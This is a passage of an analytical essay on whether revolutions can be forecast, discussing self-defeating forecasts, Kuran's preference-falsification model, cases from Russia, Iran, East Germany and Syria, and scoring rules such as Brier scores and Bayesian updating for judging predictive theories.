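In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, answered this kind of argument by arguing that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can account for the reaction before publishing. Grunberg and Modigliani used a model of a market price, and Simon used a model of election polls.

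Suppose the chance of a revolt this year is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone does, the government reads it and subsidizes bread, spending more the higher the forecast is. Every ten percentage points in the forecast lower the chance of revolt by five. If the published forecast is P per cent, the resulting chance is R(P) = 60 − 0.5P per cent.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of revolt |
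| --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

These points form a line that slopes down from 60 to 10 on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis. A published forecast is correct where this line crosses the diagonal, on which the two numbers are equal. They cross where P = 60 − 0.5P, which gives P = 40, so a forecaster who publishes 40% is right. Publishing 60%, which would have been correct if kept private, lowers the chance to 30%.

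The reaction doesn't have to be a straight line. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high, and ends on or below it, because a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast matches the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did Simon. The theorem also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, meaning prediction that nobody announces (quoted in Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

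This refutes the claim that publication always makes a correct forecast impossible. But the curve may meet the diagonal more than once. Imagine a coup that officers will join only if they expect it to succeed. If a trusted forecaster gives it a 10% chance, they stay out and its chance is 10%. If the forecaster says 90%, they join and its chance is 90%. Either forecast would be correct, so a correct forecast is very weak evidence for the forecaster's theory of coups. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone does what they expect others to do, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even where no correct private one is possible.

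### When the reaction defeats the forecast

To publish a correct forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react to it, including how much they will believe it. If the government in the bread example trusts the forecaster less and reacts half as strongly, the correct forecast is 48%, and publishing 40% leads to a 50% chance of revolt. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may therefore never find a correct public forecast, even if one exists.

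Even the direction of the reaction can be uncertain, because voters may move towards the party that leads the polls (the bandwagon effect) or towards one that trails (the underdog effect). According to UCLA Anderson Review, Pons and Tricaud found in 22,557 French elections that published rankings of candidates encourage both strategic voting and a bandwagon effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that the literature disagrees about how strong either effect is. Pollsters can compare their forecasts with vote shares after each election, whereas forecasters of revolts can check only whether a revolt happened.

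In *On the predictability of economic events*, the economist J. S. Jordan (1980) studied forecasts in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose the government declares martial law whenever the published chance of revolt reaches 50%, and martial law cuts the real chance from 70% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% then leaves the real chance at 70%, and any forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 20%, so no published forecast matches the real chance.

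Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can solve this problem by choosing between forecasts at random. In the martial law example, they could publish a figure just under 50% three times out of five and exactly 50% the other two. Revolts would then follow about half of the forecasts, as predicted. The 1954 papers proved only that a suitable forecast exists when the reaction has no jumps. Perdomo gives a practical way to learn a suitable mix of forecasts from data, with or without jumps. This is an advance, but the forecaster needs about four times as many cases to halve the error, and people have to keep reacting in the same way. The method might work for school pupils or hospital patients, but there are far fewer revolutions to learn from.

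Forecasts that match outcomes on average can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the event's real chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. The mix of forecasts that matches outcomes on average contains only forecasts very close to 50%, which are no more informative than a coin toss. A forecaster who always announced 0% would be right 99% of the time, because the announcement would make the event rare. So rewarding forecasters for accuracy can reward them for pushing events toward one outcome.

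The worst case is an opponent who reads the forecast and wants it to be wrong. A general who learns that the enemy expects an attack in the north can attack in the south. Some of the algorithms that Perdomo uses keep forecasts and outcomes matched on average even against such an opponent, but that may not make the forecasts useful. If a forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and the opponent does the opposite each time, the average forecast is 50% and the event happens half the time, even though every forecast is completely wrong.

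However, few opponents have that much control over the outcome. A president who wants to prove a forecaster wrong can refuse to resign on the predicted day, but can't fill an empty treasury. Predictions about one leader's decisions are therefore much easier to defeat than predictions about debt or wages.

### When a warning prevents the crisis

Governments pay for early-warning systems partly because they hope to prevent the events the systems predict. If an analyst warns of an uprising, and the government then imports grain and no uprising follows, the warning looks like a false alarm. Palacio-Vera notes that this makes tests of theories hard to interpret, since a correct prediction may appear false and a false one correct.

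Suppose the analyst's theory gives a 70% chance of an uprising if the government does nothing and 10% if it imports grain. A sceptic thinks the chance is 10% either way. If the government imports grain, both expect a 90% chance of calm, so a calm winter doesn't support one view over the other. If it does nothing, an uprising is seven times as likely under the analyst's theory as under the sceptic's, and calm is three times as likely under the sceptic's. The outcome therefore tests the theory only if the government does nothing, and a government that believes the warning has a strong reason to import grain.

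This also gives bad forecasters an excuse, because anyone whose predicted crisis never came can claim to have prevented it. One remedy is to publish a probability for each choice the government might make, such as the analyst's 70% and 10%, and score the one that matches what the government does. Over many warnings, some governments will act and others won't, so both probabilities can be tested. Comparing the two groups can still mislead, because governments tend to act where they see other signs of danger. If uprisings are equally common with and without grain imports, the imports may have had no effect, or they may have reduced the risk in the most dangerous cases to the level of the rest.

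Forecasters can also seal their predictions by leaving them with an archive or by publishing a digital fingerprint that later proves the text is unchanged. But a forecaster could seal ten different predictions and open only the one that came true, so the archive has to record how many there are. Sealing keeps the forecast from affecting the outcome, but a government may still notice the unrest for itself and change the outcome by importing grain. Sealing is also hard to defend when the forecast is of a massacre that a warning might prevent.

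In such cases the forecaster can publish the warning and record who read it, what they did about it and when. Researchers can then use the dates to check any claim that the warning prevented the event. If the government ordered the grain in May and the warning reached it in June, the warning did not prevent the uprising.

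## Why do revolutions take almost everyone by surprise?

A forecaster who knew exactly how people would react to a forecast would still need to know how many of them want the government gone, and under a harsh government most people hide this. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a political preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure or fear. Kuran used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions that seem inevitable afterwards astonished almost everyone at the time, including their leaders. The article appeared in April 1989, and by the end of that year communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. Kuran applied the theory to their collapse in *Now out of Never* (1991).

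### Why people hide what they want

In the 1989 model, a government and an opposition compete for support. Each citizen has a private preference x, the position they would take in a secret ballot, between 0 (complete agreement with the government) and 1 (complete agreement with the opposition). In public, everyone has to side with one or the other. Their choice depends partly on reputation, because supporters of each side reward one another, and the rewards grow with the size of the side. It also depends on integrity, because people dislike pretending, and they dislike it more the further their public position is from their private one.

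Kuran assumes that citizens know they can't change the outcome single-handedly, so they don't consider how much better life might be under a new government. A citizen who expects a share S of the population to side with the opposition will do the same if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F(S) is the reputational benefit of siding with the opposition, f(1 − S) is the benefit of siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. When almost nobody protests, F(S) is small and f(1 − S) is large, so even people who hate the government may cheer for it. As S rises, F(S) grows and f(1 − S) shrinks, until the citizen reaches a threshold and changes sides. In this model, the people who most dislike the government have the lowest thresholds.

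Because everyone's choice depends on what they expect others to do, the same country can settle at very different levels of open opposition. In one of Kuran's examples, opposition can settle at 0% or 80%. If people expect less than 50%, it shrinks to nothing, and if they expect more than 50%, it grows to 80%. In another example, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, so the tipping point is only 20%, and beyond it everyone joins. Kuran measures a country's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. This gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first example and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. Yet both countries would look equally calm to a visitor, because neither has any open opposition.

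So growing discontent needn't produce a revolt. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

### A revolt of ten people

Kuran's 1991 article has a simpler version with ten people. Each person has a threshold, which is the percentage of the group that must already be protesting before that person will join.

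| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold before | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold after | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first, person 1 protests alone. That makes 10%, but nobody else will join until 20% are protesting, so the revolt stops there. If an official then humiliates person 2, whose threshold drops from 20% to 10% as a result, person 2 joins person 1. That makes 20% and brings in person 3, which makes 30% and brings in person 4, and so on up to person 9, leaving only person 10 at home.

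The average threshold has fallen from 47 to 46. A pollster measuring the average to within five points would not notice the change. Person 2 couldn't have foreseen the revolt either without knowing the others' thresholds. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same humiliation would have produced two protesters instead of nine.

This shows why an outsider can't be certain what will happen, though they may still be able to estimate the odds. A forecaster who knew the other nine thresholds, and thought person 2's was equally likely to be 10 or 20, could correctly give the large revolt a 50% chance. The forecaster could also tell this group from one in which everyone except person 1 has a threshold of 60. In that group, no single change of mind could bring more than two people into the street.

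### What people expected in 1917, 1978 and 1989

Kuran's evidence from Russia is largely wrong guesses by well-placed people. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador cabled London that the disorders in Petrograd were "nothing serious". The tsarina thought the strikers were hooligans who would probably have stayed at home in colder weather. Peasants, workers and soldiers had well-known grievances, but the tsar's friends and enemies both expected the army to protect him. However, the regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits. On 23 February 1917, people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day all happened to be in the streets. Within days the recruits had stopped obeying orders, and on 2 March the tsar abdicated.

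Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kuran cites a talk in Switzerland early in 1917 in which Lenin said that older men like himself might not live to see the great explosion. But in the same talk Lenin called Europe "pregnant with revolution" and expected the war to cause uprisings in the coming years, so he was mainly wrong about timing. Kuran also writes that nobody seems to have expected the army to disintegrate. In February 1914, however, the former interior minister Pyotr Durnovo had warned the tsar that defeat in a war with Germany would bring social revolution, and that the army would be too demoralised to keep order. This conditional prediction was on record three years in advance and didn't depend on knowing about the food queues.

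Iran supports Kuran's argument better. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, repeatedly said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a new place of exile for him because his permission to stay in France ran out in April.

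Kuran thinks the Shah helped start the revolt by relaxing his rule. Hoping to pre-empt criticism from President Carter, he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. If many people secretly hate a government, letting some of them speak shows the rest that they are not alone. Theories that trace revolutions to worsening conditions do not easily explain this case, since the measures were popular.

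Kuran argues that Iranians had been hiding their views before the revolution. As evidence, he notes that most politically important people rushed to join the Shah's new party four years earlier, and that many later said they had resented it. But Kuran admits that anyone who had served the Shah had a strong reason to say so afterwards. His theory therefore undermines some of his own evidence, because people may falsify their preferences under the new government too.

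Kuran got a question added to a survey of East Germans by the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation. Between 17 February and 15 March 1990, interviewers asked them whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. Gieseke (2015) warns that the crisis after unification strongly influenced later interviews about East German opinion, and that researchers almost always interviewed people who had stayed in the east. The Allensbach survey came before most of that crisis, but it too left out those who had already moved west.

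Most West Germans did not predict reunification, even shortly before it happened. Scheuch reports in *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* that in 1983 only 7% thought a united Germany would definitely or probably emerge in the foreseeable future. In 1989, with reforms under way in Poland and the Soviet Union, that share had more than tripled to 23%.

### Why revolutions look inevitable afterwards

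People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, while those he had told that the British won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still rated it as more likely than people who didn't know it. According to Kuran, training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

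If this bias led the Allensbach respondents to exaggerate what they had foreseen, fewer than 23% had actually expected a revolution.

Kuran thinks hindsight also affects how historians choose their evidence. Some explain the Iranian revolution by the fall in oil revenue after 1975, which disappointed people who had expected to get richer. But Iran had contained disappointed groups throughout the previous two decades, and the economic shocks of the 1970s hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India without causing revolutions there. Explanations of the 1989 revolutions also differ. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to stress the role of the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian communists who opened the border with the West.

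However, bias accounts for only part of the difference between foresight and hindsight. Once a government has fallen, people can safely reveal what they thought of it, and historians can read the secret police files. Historians then know more than anyone did before the fall, as Kuran's theory implies.

Historians may also look for causes as large as the event. Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, argued that this is a mistake, and her argument helped to start the debate about whether revolutions are predictable. *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions* (Chazel, 2003) summarises her point that events with drastic consequences don't necessarily have causes of comparable importance. A ruler's misjudgment, or a march that happens to meet a food queue, may be why one country had a revolution and a similar one didn't.

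Keddie's point is convincing about triggers but less so about structural conditions. In the ten-person example, a single humiliation starts the revolt only because seven other people are ready to follow once enough others have joined. Kuran's own model also depends on such conditions. In one of his examples, too few people want a revolution for any change in expectations to start one. A forecaster who can't foresee the trigger may still be able to find out whether the structural conditions are present.

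### What Kuran claimed in 1995

In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) used the theory to predict that more revolutions will surprise us, because preference falsification is so common. He said he would be proved wrong by a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including when they will happen. The sociologist Randall Collins replied in the same symposium that a forecast of state breakdown doesn't have to cover the final days. Kuran did accept that researchers can identify countries where a revolution is more likely, even if they can't say when it will come.

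The prediction of further surprises soon looked right. In December 2010, a Tunisian vegetable seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police, and protests spread across the Arab world. Within two months the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt had fallen. Kuran argued in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate, that such uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly.

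Still, the prediction that revolutions will keep surprising people is easy to fulfil, because it has no deadline and covers the whole world. Someone who thought revolutions were pure accidents would have made the same prediction, so its success is only weak evidence for preference falsification.

Kuran's other claim, that some countries are identifiably at higher risk, is more useful. In *Future of Revolutions at the Fin-de-Siècle* (1997), the sociologist John Foran named Egypt, with a question mark, as a place where a revolution might come next. He looked for a combination of factors, including a loosening of control by foreign powers and economic growth that also brings debt, inflation and inequality. Egypt's revolution came fourteen years later. Kuran's theory allows this kind of forecast, but one success means little unless we also count the countries on such lists that had no revolution.

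### Can anyone measure hidden opinion?

Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that revolutions wouldn't surprise us if people had their preferences written on their foreheads. But researchers have other ways to learn people's preferences, and some communist governments used those methods. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig surveyed young East Germans for years. The share of apprentices who fully identified with the East German state fell from about half in 1985 to less than a fifth in October 1988.

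The figures showed a sharp fall in loyalty a year before the revolution, but only people with the government's permission could see them. In Czechoslovakia, every issue of the official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". This secrecy helped preserve the impression that most people supported the government.

Today researchers can use list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Each person in one randomly chosen group reads three harmless statements and says only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

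In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in China. More than 90% of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran a list experiment in Russia in 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and found much less concealment. Most respondents supported the war whichever way the researchers asked.

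These studies show that hidden opinion is partly measurable, and they undermine the idea that hidden hostility is equally likely in every dictatorship. They could help sort countries by risk, but they can't do much to predict the date of a revolt, for two reasons. First, a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group typically has a margin of error of around eight percentage points, far too wide to detect the change that set off the ten-person revolt. Second, measuring people's private preferences doesn't establish their thresholds. Two people may dislike the government equally, but one who has a government job and three children may need to see more people protest before joining.

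In 1989, Kuran hoped that it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential, and he mentioned promising work at Allensbach. But he added that announcing a high potential might set off a revolution, or prevent one by prompting the government to act. A government that commissions such surveys can also keep the results secret and use them to decide whom to arrest.

Even perfect knowledge of structural conditions might not be enough to predict a revolution. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to persuade people that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. Structural conditions affect how many people are likely to mobilise in the first equilibrium but not in the second. If real societies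 work this way, a forecaster could know everything about two countries' economies and still not know why the same recession led to protests in only one of them.

### Does the theory explain too much?

Preference falsification can seem to explain any outcome. If a government falls, people must have been hiding their opposition, and if it survives, their thresholds must have been too high. Until someone measures the thresholds, a theorist can always choose values that fit what happened.

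A fairer test of the theory is whether, as protests grow, each crowd draws in people who would have stayed away from a smaller one. Researchers have applied threshold models of this kind, which date back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work in 1978, to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. The crowds there grew from about 70,000 on 9 October 1989 to almost 500,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. Chazel reports that the models fit this period of growth but don't apply to the weeks afterwards. The sociologist Norman Braun, who fitted one of them, warned that a good fit doesn't show that such a model is enough to explain the growth. The crowds might have grown for other reasons, such as the police's decision not to shoot on 9 October.

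Any computer simulation of Kuran's theory has to fill in details he left open. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses a simulation to test his explanation of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare, which required making the theory more precise. This is progress, because a precise theory can be shown to be wrong, but a test of the simulation is partly a test of the added details.

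Some evidence suggests that expecting a bigger crowd can make people less likely to protest. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students were planning to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt the march didn't need them. However, this was a legal annual march, and safety in numbers probably matters much more under a government that shoots protesters.

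Kuran's assumption that protesters ignore their chances of changing the outcome is also doubtful. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig in 1990 and concluded in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that political discontent had brought people to the demonstrations more than economic discontent had. Opp later argued from 1990 surveys that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, hope of success probably led some of them to protest. But the respondents already knew that the protests had succeeded, so hindsight bias may have inflated the hopes they remembered.

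Charles Kurzman raises a more radical objection in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*. He holds, much like Hempel, that an explanation implies we would have expected the event if we had recognised its causes at the time. But if people in the middle of a revolution are too confused to know what they will do, understanding their experience may undermine every explanation of the revolution. On this view, a shopkeeper in Tehran in late 1978 may have had no threshold to hide, because he hadn't made up his mind. This seems plausible for many individuals, but it doesn't rule out forecasts about large numbers of them, just as undecided voters don't make election polls useless.

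Chazel concludes that sociologists should explain revolutions and stop trying to predict them. He grants that models of structural pressure can show a country moving towards a revolutionary situation, but thinks too much remains uncertain, especially whether people will mobilise. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't show that probabilistic ones are worthless.

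### The fall of Assad

On 27 November 2024, Syrian rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked government positions near Aleppo. They captured the city within days, took Hama on 5 December and entered Damascus on 8 December. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia, ending more than fifty years of rule by his family.

Many governments had been acting as if Assad would stay in power. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, and in July 2024 Italy announced that it would send an ambassador back to Damascus. Kuran uses the same kind of evidence for Iran, where foreign governments supported the Shah almost to the end. But this evidence is indirect, because a government may deal with a ruler even if it thinks his position is shaky, and none of these decisions came with a probability that anyone could check against the outcome.

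The Fund for Peace, an American research organisation, had been more explicit about the risk, ranking Syria among the world's five most fragile states in 2024. However, Syria had been near the top of that ranking for years while Assad remained in power, and the ranking doesn't estimate the chance that a government will fall within a given period. Syria was plainly at high risk, but the timing of the collapse came as a shock, a pattern similar to the one Kuran described in 1995.

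Kuran's mechanism fits Assad's fall less neatly. His 1989 article deliberately left out changes of regime that result from long civil wars, and Assad was brought down by an organised army rather than a growing crowd. Some of the causes were public knowledge. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad, and Russia was busy in Ukraine. But the soldiers' willingness to fight was much harder to observe. Each unit that abandoned its post made it more dangerous for the next one to stay, much as each new protester makes it safer for others to join. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, but four days later his army had dissolved.

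## What test should a predictive theory of political change have to pass?

Because the Fund for Peace's ranking gave Syria neither a probability nor a deadline, nobody can say whether it was a successful forecast of Assad's fall. To avoid such doubts, a theory that claims to predict political change should have to meet seven requirements:

1. Its forecasts are on record before the events.
2. They define the outcome, the place and the period.
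3. They state a probability.
4. They follow from the theory, not from its author's judgement.
5. They are more accurate than a simple benchmark forecast and than the forecasts of rival theories.
6. The score includes misses and false alarms as well as hits.
7. There are enough forecasts to make luck an unlikely explanation.

### On record, with a deadline

In *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, Ray and Russett (1996) answered critics who thought the failure to predict the end of the Cold War had discredited scientific theories of international politics. They argued that accurate predictions are valuable partly because a theorist can't adjust them to fit an outcome nobody knows yet. Two theories that explain every past war equally well may disagree about the next ten years, and we can then judge between them by what happens. The philosopher Robert Northcott makes a similar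 point about elections in *Prediction, history and political science*, where he notes that many pundits can plausibly explain the last five results but few can predict five in a row.

A forecast can be on record and still be impossible to check. In *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science*, Andrew Miller used a collection of 5,559 articles from leading international relations journals. Of these, 817 contained some kind of prediction, but only 27 contained a prediction of a specific event within a stated period. Miller judged that just 12 contained a prediction that events could prove wrong, even after giving doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt. Miller also cites a lecture in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer said that Western policy would end with Ukraine getting "wrecked". Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 makes this look prescient, but Mearsheimer gave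 no date and didn't define "wrecked".

Miller wants scholars to register their predictions on a public website that logs every change, and to cover every known case to which their theory applies so that they can't pick the easy ones. Miller found 23 checkable predictions in the 12 articles, and 18 of them (78%) were correct, but the scholars may well have chosen easy cases.

The length of the period matters because a prediction is more likely to come true by chance over a long one. Suppose a country has a 1% risk of revolution every year. The chance of at least one revolution in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the chance is 45%. Someone who names ten countries with a 2% risk can therefore expect four or five of them to have a revolution within 30 years, without knowing anything else about them. Over a single year, most likely none of them would. In the 27 articles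 that Miller examined, the median predicted event was eight years away, and the most distant was 78 years away.

Forecasters should state a probability because words like "likely" are too vague to score. A yes-or-no forecast would also leave out useful warnings. Suppose revolutions normally happen in 2% of countries a year, and a theory gives one country a 20% chance. The best yes-or-no forecast is still "no", even though the country's risk is ten times the normal rate.

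### Is it the theory that predicts?

If a scholar who has studied Egypt for 30 years uses a theory to correctly predict a revolution there, the prediction may have come from the scholar's experience and not from the theory. One way to find out is to have someone else apply the theory to the same data and see whether they get the same forecast. The most accurate participants in forecasting competitions don't have to say which theory they used, if any, so their success is evidence of their skill.

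Political scientists also disagree about what kind of prediction a theory should make. In *On prediction in political science*, Dowding and Charles Miller (2019) distinguish scientific from pragmatic prediction. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021) describes a scientific prediction as a logical implication of a theory. It is conditional and concerns a type of event. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so rational players both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This applies to any two governments in that position, but we can't use it to forecast which two will fall out next March. A pragmatic prediction, or forecast, is about a particular event like that, and it may explain nothing.

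Dowding and Miller think that the main aim of political science is to explain, which requires scientific prediction but not necessarily forecasts. Dowding's *Why Forecast?* uses astronomy as an example. Astronomers can forecast eclipses but not when a meteorite will land on the White House lawn, and nobody thinks less of astronomy for that.

This is a good defence of theories that aim only to explain. But astronomers' theories remain credible despite their ignorance about the meteorite because those theories have passed thousands of other tests, and theories of revolution have no comparable record. A theory that makes only conditional predictions also has to be tested on cases where the conditions hold. And anyone who claims to have foreseen a revolution is claiming to have forecast it, so we should judge the claim as a forecast.

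Ray and Russett also regarded predictions as conditional, and used the word "prophecy" for an unconditional statement about the future, such as that World War III will begin at 2 p.m. on a certain day. Andrew Miller turns this into a scoring rule: the theorist registers the conditions along with the forecast, and if a condition changes, the case doesn't count for or against the theory. For example, if a theory predicts a mutiny because the soldiers are unpaid, and the government reads the forecast and pays them, the theory hasn't failed when no mutiny occurs.

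Cancelling a forecast when its conditions change is fair to the theory, but some condition nearly always changes, and a theorist whose forecast failed has an incentive to find one that did. The theorist should therefore state in the registration how large a change cancels the forecast, and someone else should decide whether it happened. The number of cancelled forecasts also matters, because a theory whose conditions rarely last long enough to be tested can't give much warning.

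### Beating a simple forecast

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the difference and average the squares over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

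Scores for rare events need a benchmark, because they look excellent even when the forecaster knows almost nothing. Suppose 2% of countries have a revolution in a given year. Someone who always says "no revolution" is right 98% of the time. Someone who always forecasts 2% scores

0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196.

A model is useful only if it scores lower than the benchmark's 0.0196. Its skill is the percentage by which it reduces that score, so a model that scores 0.017 has a skill of 1 − 0.017/0.0196, or 13%.

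That sounds poor, but a model could earn it like this over 1,000 country-years (one country for one year):

| Group | Country-years | Forecast | Revolutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 100 | 17% | 17 |
| All others | 900 | 0.33% | 3 |

The model placed 17 of the 20 revolutions in a tenth of the country-years, which would be very helpful to an embassy deciding where to send its analysts. But 83 of the 100 high-risk country-years had no revolution, so a forecaster who predicted one in each of them would have raised almost five false alarms for every hit. Anyone who reports the 17 hits should also report the false alarms, because a forecaster could catch all 20 revolutions by predicting one in every country every year.

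The choice of benchmark can decide the result. Miller suggests several, including rival theories, the predictions of large language models and a 50–50 chance. For rare events, a 50–50 chance is far too easy to beat. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and compared with that, the person who always says 2% would have a skill of 92%. The base rate is a much better benchmark for revolutions, and "no change" is better for things that change slowly, such as a country's form of government.

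Forecasting better than rival theories is a harder test than beating the base rate. A theory that traces revolutions to public debt might beat the base rate only because indebted countries also tend to be poor. If a theory based on poverty forecasts equally well, the debt theory's success is no reason to believe that debt matters.

### How much should one success count?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let T be the claim that the theory is right, and E the predicted event. Then the probability of T after the event is

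P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)].

Suppose we initially give the theory a 10% chance of being right. It gives a certain country a 20% chance of state breakdown within five years, while the chance would be only 5% if the theory were wrong. If the state does break down, the probability that the theory is right becomes

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 31%.

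One correct prediction triples our confidence in the theory from 10% to about 30%, so the theory is still probably wrong. A second, independent correct prediction of the same kind would raise our confidence to 64%. If the state survives instead, our confidence falls only from 10% to about 9%, because survival was the more likely outcome whether or not the theory is right.

The strength of the evidence from a successful prediction depends on how much more probable the event was if the theory is right than if it is wrong. In this example it was four times as probable. Now suppose a forecaster allows 30 years, and the event has a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 45% chance if it is wrong. The event's probability under the theory is much higher this time, but it is only twice the probability if the theory is wrong, so a hit raises our belief in the theory only from 10% to 18%.

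The calculation also assumes that we picked the theory before we knew the result. If fifty theorists each make one forecast that has a 2% chance of coming true by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed, and journalists will mostly cover the forecasts that succeeded.

Luck is hard to rule out with only a few forecasts. If a theorist gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But if each event actually had a 50% chance, seven or more would still happen 17% of the time. With 100 events that each had a 50% chance, 70 or more would almost never happen.

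Miller admits that this is a serious problem for theories about rare events, and proposes pooling a theory's predictions across countries and years. If a theory gives fifty countries a 20% chance of breakdown within five years, it implies about ten breakdowns, whereas a rival that gives each a 5% chance implies two or three. Five years might then be enough to choose between them. However, the cases have to be reasonably independent. In 1989, collapses in some countries made collapses in others more likely, so a theory that predicted all of them would deserve credit for fewer successes than there were countries.

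### Lakatos and novel facts

A theorist whose forecast fails can usually save the theory by amending it. Suppose someone claims that governments fall when they can't pay their soldiers, and then a bankrupt king survives. The theorist replies that the king's guards were foreigners with nowhere else to go, which may be true or may be an excuse.

Imre Lakatos thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of assumptions they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other hypotheses they alter when predictions fail. He accepted changes to the belt, but required that each one predict a novel fact, meaning something the previous version gave no reason to expect, and that at least some of these predictions succeed. He called a programme progressive if it met this test, and degenerating if its supporters only ever explained what had already happened. One of his favourite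 examples of success was Halley's comet. Halley used Newton's theory to predict that it would return around the end of 1758, and it did, sixteen years after he died.

By this standard, the theorist can keep the amendment about foreign guards if it leads to new predictions. The amended theory implies that other bankrupt rulers with foreign guards survived more often than those with local troops. The theorist can check this in kingdoms they haven't yet studied, without waiting for a new bankruptcy.

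The philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact already known can still count as novel if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory, and Lakatos came to accept this. The standard example is the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades before Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it. If Zahar is right, retrodiction can provide novel facts too.

### Can the past provide the test?

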